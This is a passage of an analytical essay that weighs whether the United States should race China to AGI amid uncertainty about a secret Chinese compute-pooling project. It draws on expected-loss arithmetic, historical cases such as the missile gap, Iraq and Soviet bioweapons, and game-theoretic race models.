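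If Beijing wanted a secret pooling project, a body like this could run it. But the officials described spies who get chips for Chinese companies, and a state that was pooling chips for one project would presumably send them to that project instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also points out that AI still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Overall, the evidence shows that the Chinese government badly wants chips, wants AI used everywhere, and has begun to take AGI seriously. It doesn't show a national AGI project, though it makes such a project more plausible than it was in 2024.

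### Would being first be decisive, and would a crash programme help?

Katzke and Futerman argue that AGI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It would have to increase military power suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities has not lost decisively. They think superintelligence fits this description better than AGI does. A country might benefit from AGI mainly by using it throughout its economy, and inventing AGI first does not guarantee a lead in doing so.

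Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon erase any lead. The best reply is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair point, but it supports a wide range of possible losses rather than a certain total loss. A Chinese lead could also do serious damage without being decisive, for example through cyberattacks on countries with weak defences.

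A secret Chinese project would also have to reach advanced AI before American developers did. Pooling might at best give China about as much compute as one American developer, and the United States has several. They are already moving fast. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, by Brookings' count. Kuiken's proposed programme would cost at most $30 billion over several years, less than 5% of that one-year total. Money on that scale wouldn't change much. A programme that merged the laboratories or gave them priority for power and chips might, but it would be far more disruptive.

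Export controls might do more. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips, the ratio could fall to about two. Controls also work against a hidden project, as Harithas pointed out, and they don't require American developers to take more risks. But they leak, as the spy ministry's campaign shows, and Washington has loosened them several times. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign that the American government isn't consistently racing either.

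### Worst cases and probabilities

Some invented numbers help show what the decision depends on. Suppose that racing would do the United States 10 units of harm through accidents and provocation. A secret Chinese project would do 100 units of harm to the United States, but racing would reduce that to 60. If the chance of such a project is p, the expected harm is 100p without racing and 10 + 60p with it. Racing does less expected harm only when 40p is greater than 10, which means p must be above 25%.

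If the chance that China pools its compute is 10%, the expected loss is 16 from racing and 10 from not racing. At 50%, it is 40 from racing and 50 from not racing. A planner who assumes the worst case sets the chance at 100%, where the loss is 70 from racing and 100 from not racing, so racing looks clearly better. The planner would reach the same conclusion even if the real chance were 2%, because they never estimate it.

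In July 2026, four ChinaTalk writers estimated the chance of a related scenario, in which Beijing keeps a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos for government use and releases only a weakened version. The scenario includes some pooling, since the state presses other developers to hand over compute. The writers gave it chances of 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. The average, 22.5%, is just below the threshold, but this is a coincidence because the costs behind the threshold are invented.

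The spread among the four estimates is more informative. With these losses, the writer who estimated 45% should favour racing and the other three should not, even though all four follow Chinese AI closely.

The calculation so far assumes that racing doesn't change the chance of a secret Chinese project, but an American crash programme might lead Beijing to start the project Washington feared. Rendall and colleagues think China could feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Suppose that racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a secret project. If p is the chance without racing, the expected loss from racing is then 16 + 60p, and racing is the better choice only if p is above 40%.

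A much larger loss can lower the probability needed to justify racing. If a secret project caused a loss of 1,000 and racing still prevented 40% of it, racing would be justified at any probability above 2.5%. This is the best argument for racing on thin evidence, but it works only if the amount of loss racing prevents grows with the total. If racing still prevented a loss of only 40, the threshold would stay at 25%.

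| Assumptions | Racing pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| Racing costs 10, a secret project costs 100, racing removes 40 | 25% |
| The same, but racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance | 40% |
| A secret project costs 1,000 and racing removes 400 | 2.5% |
| The larger loss, and racing adds 10 percentage points | 17.5% |
| The larger loss, and racing costs 100 | 25% |

Provoking the project matters more as the stakes rise, because the resulting loss would be larger. If racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of the project and removes 40% of the loss, the threshold never falls below 15%, however large the loss becomes. Higher stakes probably also increase the harm from racing, which the last row covers, because an AI system that could cause the United States a loss of 1,000 in Chinese hands might do similar damage if Americans built it and lost control of it.

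Worst-case planning still has a serious defence, because power stations, chip factories and secure data centres take years to build, and a government that waits for proof may get it too late. Kuiken made roughly this point when he said that Washington shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies. But long lead times only justify an early start on things that are slow to build. Skipping safety tests has no lead time, so a government could decide to do it the day after it found a Chinese project.

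An average is also a poor guide to a gamble that a country can take only once, because some losses are permanent. Losing control of an AI system could be one of them. Suppose the expected loss of 10 from racing comes from a 1% chance of an accident with a loss of 1,000. The worst outcome of racing is then about ten times as bad as the worst outcome of not racing, so someone who consistently plans for the worst case would not race. People who use worst-case reasoning to support racing usually apply it to China but not to the technology.

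The best argument for racing despite the uncertainty is that rivals deceive. If Beijing knew that Washington acts only when the estimated probability of Chinese compute pooling is above 25%, it could try to keep that estimate at 20%. This is a good reason to discount reassuring evidence that Beijing controls, but not to ignore all evidence, because a rival can also bluff a country that always assumes the worst into an expensive and dangerous programme. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that the leaders of a government project could take catastrophic risks if they wrongly believed they were in a race, and notes that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress before. It recommends that any such project spend heavily on intelligence about China.

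### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from what supporters of racing already believe, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should fear an American race as well as a Chinese one.

The first danger is war. If China's leaders understood that an American project could neutralise their nuclear deterrent, they would have a reason to attack its data centres before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this if China didn't grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could also try to keep its project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely to work. Or China might hold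 off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be very close and the United States would have no lead that gave it time to work on safety. Espionage makes things worse either way, because China keeps up if its spies succeed and has more reason to use force if they fail.

Racing also makes it harder to keep control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability, which would leave engineers less time to make their control methods work. If the engineers did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

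They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If c is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10c for holding back and 1 + c for racing. Holding back is better whenever c is above one in nine, so a country should race only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival is racing. They therefore think even quite poor verification could support an agreement.

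Another of their examples has a very different threshold. In it, the US government estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cares only about national survival will race, because 10% is less than 20%. A modest suspicion of China is enough to favor racing here, mainly because the example assumes that racing removes the danger from China completely. If racing removed only 40% of that danger, the combined risk from racing would be about 21%, and holding back would be slightly safer at 20%.

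The paper shows that racing is dangerous on its supporters' assumptions, but not that it is always the worse choice. In a trust dilemma, Washington's better choice would be to race if it knew that China was racing. Rendall and colleagues also have some doubts about the war scenario, since it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another to stop what looks like harmless research, though they don't rule it out. The hope for an agreement depends on big projects being hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that control would be harder if developers could train superintelligence across many sites, and such joint training is one way China might pool its compute.

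### What is a one-year lead for?

In a comment on Lovely's article in Obsolete, Gwern imagined that the United States races and gets AGI a year before China, and asked, "Then what?" He argued that the American success would show everyone that AGI is possible, and that China would then declare an emergency and start racing in earnest. During that year, he wrote, Washington could sabotage Chinese AI programmes by hacking, seek approval for air strikes on the Chinese mainland, license the technology to Beijing, or simply enjoy the economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. He suspected that nobody would be willing to carry out the plans that would preserve the lead.

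Aschenbrenner answers that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment and put more work into safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China won't attack first, that the United States can then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses, and that the American government will care enough about safety to use the lead this way. Another possible answer is that AGI would speed up AI research so much that a one-year lead would keep growing, but according to Katzke and Futerman, control is hardest during such a sudden leap.

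Secret pooling creates a further problem for Aschenbrenner's answer. A country can use its lead to work on safety only if it knows it has one. If the US races because China might have a hidden project, it can't tell whether it is ahead. The same worst-case assumption that led it to race would also justify never slowing down, so even a large lead would do very little for safety.

### When silence and openness both count as deception

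Observers can easily interpret any Chinese behaviour as a sign of a secret project. They can take secrecy about a commission's plans as evidence that Beijing has something to hide, but a published target for computing power may also be a feint, as Harithas suggested. When Xi praised openness at an AI conference in July 2026, one of the ChinaTalk writers thought the speech might be a show for foreigners, because Xi had made similar promises about trade in 2017 and then used economic coercion against China's neighbours. Even releasing open-weight models can look hostile. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that China does this as a strategy to make other countries dependent on it.

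Each of these readings may be right. The committee's claim is about commercial dependence, and Congress can test it by looking at subsidies and prices. But it is a mistake to use all of them to support the same belief. Silence is evidence of a secret project only if it is more likely when there is a project than when there isn't. Openness is then more likely when there isn't one, so it must count at least slightly against the project. If someone treats both silence and openness as signs of deception, no Chinese behaviour could change their belief, so Chinese behaviour can't be evidence for it.

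Such a belief could still be true. Zhang gave a 45% chance to Beijing keeping its best model in-house, "even though we won't find out", and we wouldn't find out if the secret were well kept. But then nobody could learn that the danger had passed either, so a race begun for this reason would have no clear point at which to stop. People who doubt that China is racing can make the same mistake by dismissing the mention of AGI in the five-year plan as a translation problem and the spy ministry's campaign as ordinary catching up.

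Gwern avoided this in *The State of Chinese AI* by writing down in advance what would surprise him. He told readers to check after 12 months whether the world's best AI data centre was in mainland China, and after 18 months whether they were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better than any Western one. His questions can't rule out a hidden cluster, but someone who fears one could list possible signs of it in advance, such as leading researchers who stop publishing or Chinese companies that suddenly can't get chips they have paid for. If none of these signs appeared, that person should worry less about a hidden cluster.

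## What happened when states feared hidden programmes before?

American officials have planned around hidden programmes before, with similar gaps in their knowledge. They overestimated Germany's work on an atomic bomb, the Soviet missile force and Iraq's arsenal, and they underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. Learning that a threat was small or imaginary did not stop the American response, though it may have limited the missile build-up of the 1960s. These four famous cases can't show how often such fears are justified, because historians pay more attention to big mistakes than to estimates that were about right.

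### The German atomic bomb

Physicists who had fled Hitler began the push for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one. This fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic research laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence on the German work. He assumed German scientists were as capable as American ones. His warning also supported his request for a faster American programme.

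He was right about what the Germans knew. But in 1942, as the United States moved from research to production, German officials concluded that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to build one soon either. They kept only a modest project on nuclear reactors. The two governments had similar knowledge but made opposite decisions, so anyone who judged Germany by what its scientists could do would have wrongly concluded that it was building a bomb.

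By the end of 1943, British intelligence had worked out that a German bomb was unlikely. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would expect if he were working on a secret bomb, and saw no sign of the industrial effort a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944. But he refused to treat the conclusion as final until someone had explained away repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, which was almost impossible to do from outside Germany.

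Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies through Europe to seize laboratories, documents and physicists. In November 1944, it found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, as later calling this evidence "irrefutable" and noting that it came eight months before the first American test. He was less sure at the time, and Groves seems to have had doubts until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials in spring 1945.

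The news did not slow the Manhattan Project, which had other purposes by then. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in *Rotblat Account* that Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

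Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls him the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the story is more complicated. It seems to have become public only when Rotblat told it in 1985. Security officers had suspected him of spying, and officially he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

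The reason he heard most often from colleagues who stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. None of these reasons depended on Germany. According to CERN Courier, few people at the laboratory questioned carrying on, although they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

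In his comment on Lovely's article in Obsolete, Gwern argued that the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked what winning would achieve once they had no real rival. An American bomb was bound to make other countries want one, especially the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949. Starting the project was still reasonable given what anyone knew in 1942, but the leaders don't seem to have decided in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

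### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials feared that by about 1961 the Soviets would have enough missiles to destroy most American nuclear forces in a surprise attack, as the journalist and historian Fred Kaplan explained in the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

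Bombers had already caused a similar scare. At an air show in 1955, Soviet pilots repeatedly flew the same planes past foreign observers, and American analysts came to expect about 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. The CIA's economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be building anywhere near that many. According to Kaplan, people who believed in the threat decided that Moscow must have switched to missiles and kept the figure of 500.

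The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the new fear. In February 1959 he claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history. Khrushchev was bluffing, and he could find out how well the bluff was working because the Soviets had recruited an American colonel with access to the secret US estimates.

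The US intelligence agencies set out their shared view in National Intelligence Estimates, with disagreements in the footnotes. Parkinson and Potter compare the forecast that the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
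| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecasters had not identified a single Soviet ICBM site outside the test range. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the estimate's text as published by the State Department, shows that they reasoned partly from what Soviet planners would need. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would let the Soviets do severe damage to American bomber bases. They saw no sign of the crash programme needed to provide that many, so they chose a lower number. The forecasters were right that there was no crash programme, but they still overestimated the mid-1961 force by a factor of 35 to 50. Harithas used much the same method when he reasoned from what an imagined Chinese planner ought to want.

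American analysts had missed the Soviet leaders' decision to deploy only a handful of SS-6s, the first Soviet ICBMs, and wait for a better design. The SS-6 was reliable but enormous, and crews could not leave its super-cold fuel in the missile for long. The analysts saw that the tests were continuing and assumed that a large deployment would follow.

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. The Air Force thought American intelligence was missing other sites. This was possible, since U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country. At the CIA, Roland Inlow and his colleagues used information from American missile contractors to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Analysts could miss a launch site, but they were unlikely to miss construction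 on that scale. Even so, the CIA's forecasts stayed far too high for another year.

This argument continued into the 1970s, when, according to Kaplan, some Air Force officers were still showing slides of a medieval tower in Siberia and saying that it could contain an ICBM. Kaplan used the same kind of reasoning as Inlow in reply, asking where the missile's command post and supplies were.

Officials also confused the public by mixing figures for what a country could build with figures for what it was likely to build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that until January 1960, the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could build, and people compared this with how many the United States planned to build. When the department switched to how many the Soviets would probably build, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the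 measure had changed. Officials still made forecasts of what an adversary could do after the Cold War. In 1999, US intelligence agencies warned that Iran "could" test an ICBM in the second half of the next decade, but Iran did not test one in that period.

John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960 and preferred the Air Force's numbers. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that officials kept him in the dark until he took office. Kennedy admitted that the figures were disputed, but said that if the country was going to err, "I want us to err on the side of security."

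The evidence improved quickly after August 1960, when an American Corona satellite returned the first usable pictures of the Soviet Union from space. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. Satellite photographs from June and July showed two ICBM complexes. In September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

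They did this without complete information. They believed they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they allowed for a few sites they hadn't found. The Air Force still put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers, but the agencies' new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963 turned out to be accurate. The photographs also confirmed a threat to Europe, since the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles.

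The United States built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs anyway. That autumn, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended buying more long-range missiles and aircraft. By Kaplan's account, the Joint Chiefs wanted 2,000 Minutemen, the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 and the White House wanted 600. McNamara told Kennedy that 1,000 was the lowest number the chiefs would accept. He was already cancelling other weapons and didn't want a revolt.

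Tim Naftali, another historian on the panel, described the number as political insurance in case the Soviets suddenly began a large programme and pulled ahead within four years. General Maxwell Taylor warned in 1961, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, that many Americans seemed to believe security required ever-larger missile forces. He thought the administration might need a major effort to persuade them that a slower build-up was right.

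A third panellist, the historian John Prados, thought discovering the truth had led Washington to cut back the Minuteman programme. This fits Kaplan's account, because 1,000 missiles was far fewer than the military wanted. The satellite pictures probably made it easier to refuse 2,000, though they weren't enough to get the number down to 600. The Air Force later put three warheads on each of 550 Minutemen, which brought the total above 2,000 warheads.

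Wohlstetter (1974), a nuclear strategist, objected that people had learned the wrong lesson from the missile gap. He argued that the United States had expected a gap for about three years and then underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer. He also pointed out that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since the late 1950s. If he was right, anyone who discounted every alarming forecast because of the missile gap would have been wrong for most of the following decade.

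Exposing the bluff also had drawbacks. A deputy secretary of defense announced publicly that the United States was ahead, which ended the pretence Khrushchev's security policy depended on. Naftali believes that Khrushchev responded by putting pressure on the Americans around the world in 1962, and that this led to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy could have sent Khrushchev a private message instead, but Naftali doesn't claim to know whether that would have worked better.

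Lovely compared the Commission's report with the missile gap on the day it came out, and added that OpenAI's chief lobbyist had warned of a "compute gap" a week earlier. The comparison shows well how a claim with little evidence can become popular. It fits secret pooling less well, because Khrushchev claimed missiles he didn't have, while a Chinese government with a hidden project would have to understate what it had.

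### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

American analysts approached Iraq with an earlier intelligence failure in mind. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors discovered that Saddam Hussein's nuclear weapons programme was much larger than Western intelligence had believed. Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. When the inspectors left in 1998, many analysts presumed that Iraq would restart its weapons programmes.

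In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They wrote that they were "seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD [weapons of mass destruction] efforts" because Iraq was so good at concealment. They were thus treating gaps in the evidence as a reason to think there was more to find.

Some of the evidence that seemed to support this presumption was unreliable. A defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories, which would have explained why nobody had found a factory, but he had invented the story. The CIA thought Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. Analysts also reported growing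 activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, but a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb later found that the apparent increase might have come from satellites photographing those sites more often.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. They found no stockpiles of banned chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, suggested in January 2003 that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence could itself be evidence that Iraq wasn't cooperating. The United States and its allies invaded that March.

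The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991, apart from some old leftovers. Saddam still hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended. Iraq had done much of the destruction in secret and kept poor records, so it could not have proved that it had disarmed even if it had tried harder.

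Kaplan called Iraq a very close parallel to the missile gap. He said that Saddam was bluffing, like Khrushchev, and hoped to deter both the United States and Iran, and that many Iraqi officials believed the weapons existed. Kaplan also noted that people who became senior members of the Bush administration had called for Saddam's removal in 1998. When the weapons were not found, the administration defended the war by citing Saddam's intentions and the chance to build a democracy, and American troops stayed until 2011.

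### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, which had no system of inspections. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, said that it had more than 30,000 workers and that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of a war starting.

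Western governments knew something was wrong but badly underestimated the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading opponent of biological weapons, found this plausible for years. In 1992 he took a team to Sverdlovsk, and they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

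The programme's full scale became clear only when insiders talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. Satellites helped much less than they had with missiles, because a plant that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines.

Officials who assumed the worst in 1975 would have been much closer to the truth than those who waited for proof. This makes the Soviet programme the strongest historical argument for worst-case planning. It also resembles secret compute pooling more closely than the missile gap does, because the Soviet state used equipment with civilian uses, hid the work among ordinary businesses and denied it.

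But assuming the worst doesn't determine how to respond. Vaccines, detectors, protective equipment and pressure for inspections would all have helped. Making American anthrax would have added little, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. When the British and American governments learned the truth, they pressed Soviet leaders in private and obtained visits to some of the sites. Neither government restarted its own weapons programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it, but Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors. A supporter of racing could reply that anthrax is a poor comparison, because being first with AGI might bring an advantage that no defence could offset.

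The Soviet Union also assumed the worst, and ran its secret programme partly out of fear that the United States was hiding one. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had believed this. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991 and finding no such programme.

### How far do these cases apply to AI chips?

Timing only partly explains how much good news mattered. By the time it came in 1944, the Manhattan Project had already built its giant factories. In 1961 the United States had yet to build most of its Minuteman missiles, which may be why the satellite pictures had some effect. But in Iraq the inspectors reported before the invasion and still didn't prevent it. In all three cases, the American effort had supporters who wanted it for reasons other than the original fear.

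American AI companies have plenty of reasons to build data centres besides fear of a secret Chinese project, such as winning customers, so proof that no such project existed would probably not make them stop. A US government crash programme for AGI doesn't exist yet, so it has no workforce or contractors to defend it. Reassuring evidence would therefore be most likely to affect such a programme before Washington started it.

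The history is a limited guide to Chinese compute because AI chips have many commercial uses, whereas an ICBM launcher has one purpose. American officials could learn most of what they needed to know about the missile threat by counting launchers, but a count of chips is less informative. Chips are more like Iraq's aluminium tubes or Biopreparat's fermenters, which also had more than one possible use.

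Chips are also quicker to redirect than missiles are to deploy. In 1961 the US agencies thought that the Soviets needed more than 18 months to get a new launch site working, and that satellites would reveal any large building programme. A government could reassign an existing cluster without building anything, though gathering chips or linking distant sites would require construction.

On the other hand, chips are easier to count than Soviet missiles were. In 1960 the CIA was trying to estimate production at factories closed to outsiders. China still depends on foreign chips and machinery that analysts can partly trace, so estimates of its total vary by a factor of about three. The forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was wrong by a factor of at least 35. Smuggling already makes China's chips harder to count, and counting them will get harder as China makes more of its own chips and machinery.

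Inlow's method might still work for a hidden AI project. Analysts could list what such a project would need, including power, cooling, fast networks and scarce researchers, and then look for all of these together. But the signs would be harder to spot, because a big data centre needs far fewer than 500,000 construction workers and China is building many data centres for ordinary reasons.

Software is even harder to assess, because nobody can photograph how capable a model is. Two identical clusters could produce very different models if one team had better methods. A finished model is also a file that a spy can copy. The Soviets stole American bomb designs during the war but still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a country that stole a model would need only enough chips to run it. Outsiders can test models that Chinese companies release, but not one that the state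 keeps secret. They would probably need an insider to learn about a secret model, and Pasechnik did not defect until 14 years after the biological weapons treaty took effect.

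## What do formal models say about information in a race?

Historical cases involve many causes, so it is hard to tell how much difference information made. Game theorists avoid this problem by modeling a simplified race between a few players. They specify what each player wants and knows, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. They can then change what the players know while keeping everything else the same.

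Formal models differ on whether a race becomes safer when rivals know more about each other. Most assume that each side knows it has a rival and is unsure only how capable that rival is. But the fear of secret compute pooling is partly about whether a rival project exists at all, and uncertainty about that can lead to different conclusions.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that several later ones build on. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a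 safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium under three conditions:

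- No team knows any capability, even its own. This could happen if a team knows what resources it has but not how hard AI is to build. All teams choose a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.
- Each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams gamble.
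- Every team knows every capability. The leading team's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the next team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

Suppose there are two teams with capabilities between 0 and 2, and e is 1. With no information, both teams take full precautions. If they know only their own capabilities, each team's safety level is half its capability. If they know both, the leader's safety level equals its lead. The risk of disaster is then:

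| What the teams know | Capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 | Capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

The 80% arises because the leader must cut safety until the other team cannot beat it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.7, and the other team could win with a safety level just below 0.3. The other team would take that gamble because it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.2, where the other team would have to give up all precautions to match its score. When the teams are far apart, the same knowledge makes the race safer because the weaker team cannot catch up.

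In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues say that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas only partly support this. Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but it can fall when teams that know only their own capability also learn each other's. If e and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they also know each other's. The paper acknowledges this exception, but not in the abstract.

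### What luck changes

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

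The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the older model.

Luck matters most when the two sides are close. If two states know they are equally capable, the older model predicts that neither will take any precautions. With luck included, each state's safety level is 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.9, the level is 0.22 when m is 10, 0.44 when m is 5, and 1 (full safety) when m is 2. When m is low, cutting corners adds a lot of risk but improves the chance of winning only a little.

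Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race in which states know nobody's capability, including their own, is still at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own. Whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities too depends on m. In a simulation with a maximum capability of 1.44 and e at 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities was riskier than knowing only their own when m was above about 6, and safer when m was below that. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. The added risk from learning they are close outweighs the benefit of learning they are far apart only when a small lead is likely to decide the race.

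It is unclear which side of that line AI is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in the early stages of research, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. If more compute reliably produces better AI, m is probably high, and publishing how close China is might make the race more dangerous. If progress depends on unpredictable ideas, m is lower and openness should help. They admit that m is difficult to measure, so their model doesn't settle whether the United States would be safer if it knew more about China's compute.

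They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by running risky tests before the race ends. This possibility makes the race more dangerous, because each state benefits less from its own caution. It also seems closer to AI, where every serious competitor trains and tests powerful models during the race.

### A rival that may not exist

Both models assume that everyone knows how many competitors there are. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that later work could let states choose to stay out of the race, but in their own model both states always take part.

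One way to add doubt to the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues is to assume that an American team isn't sure whether a Chinese team exists, but a Chinese team would know about the American one. Neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and e and μ are both 0.5. If there is no Chinese team, the American team wins whatever it does, so taking precautions doesn't reduce its chance of winning.

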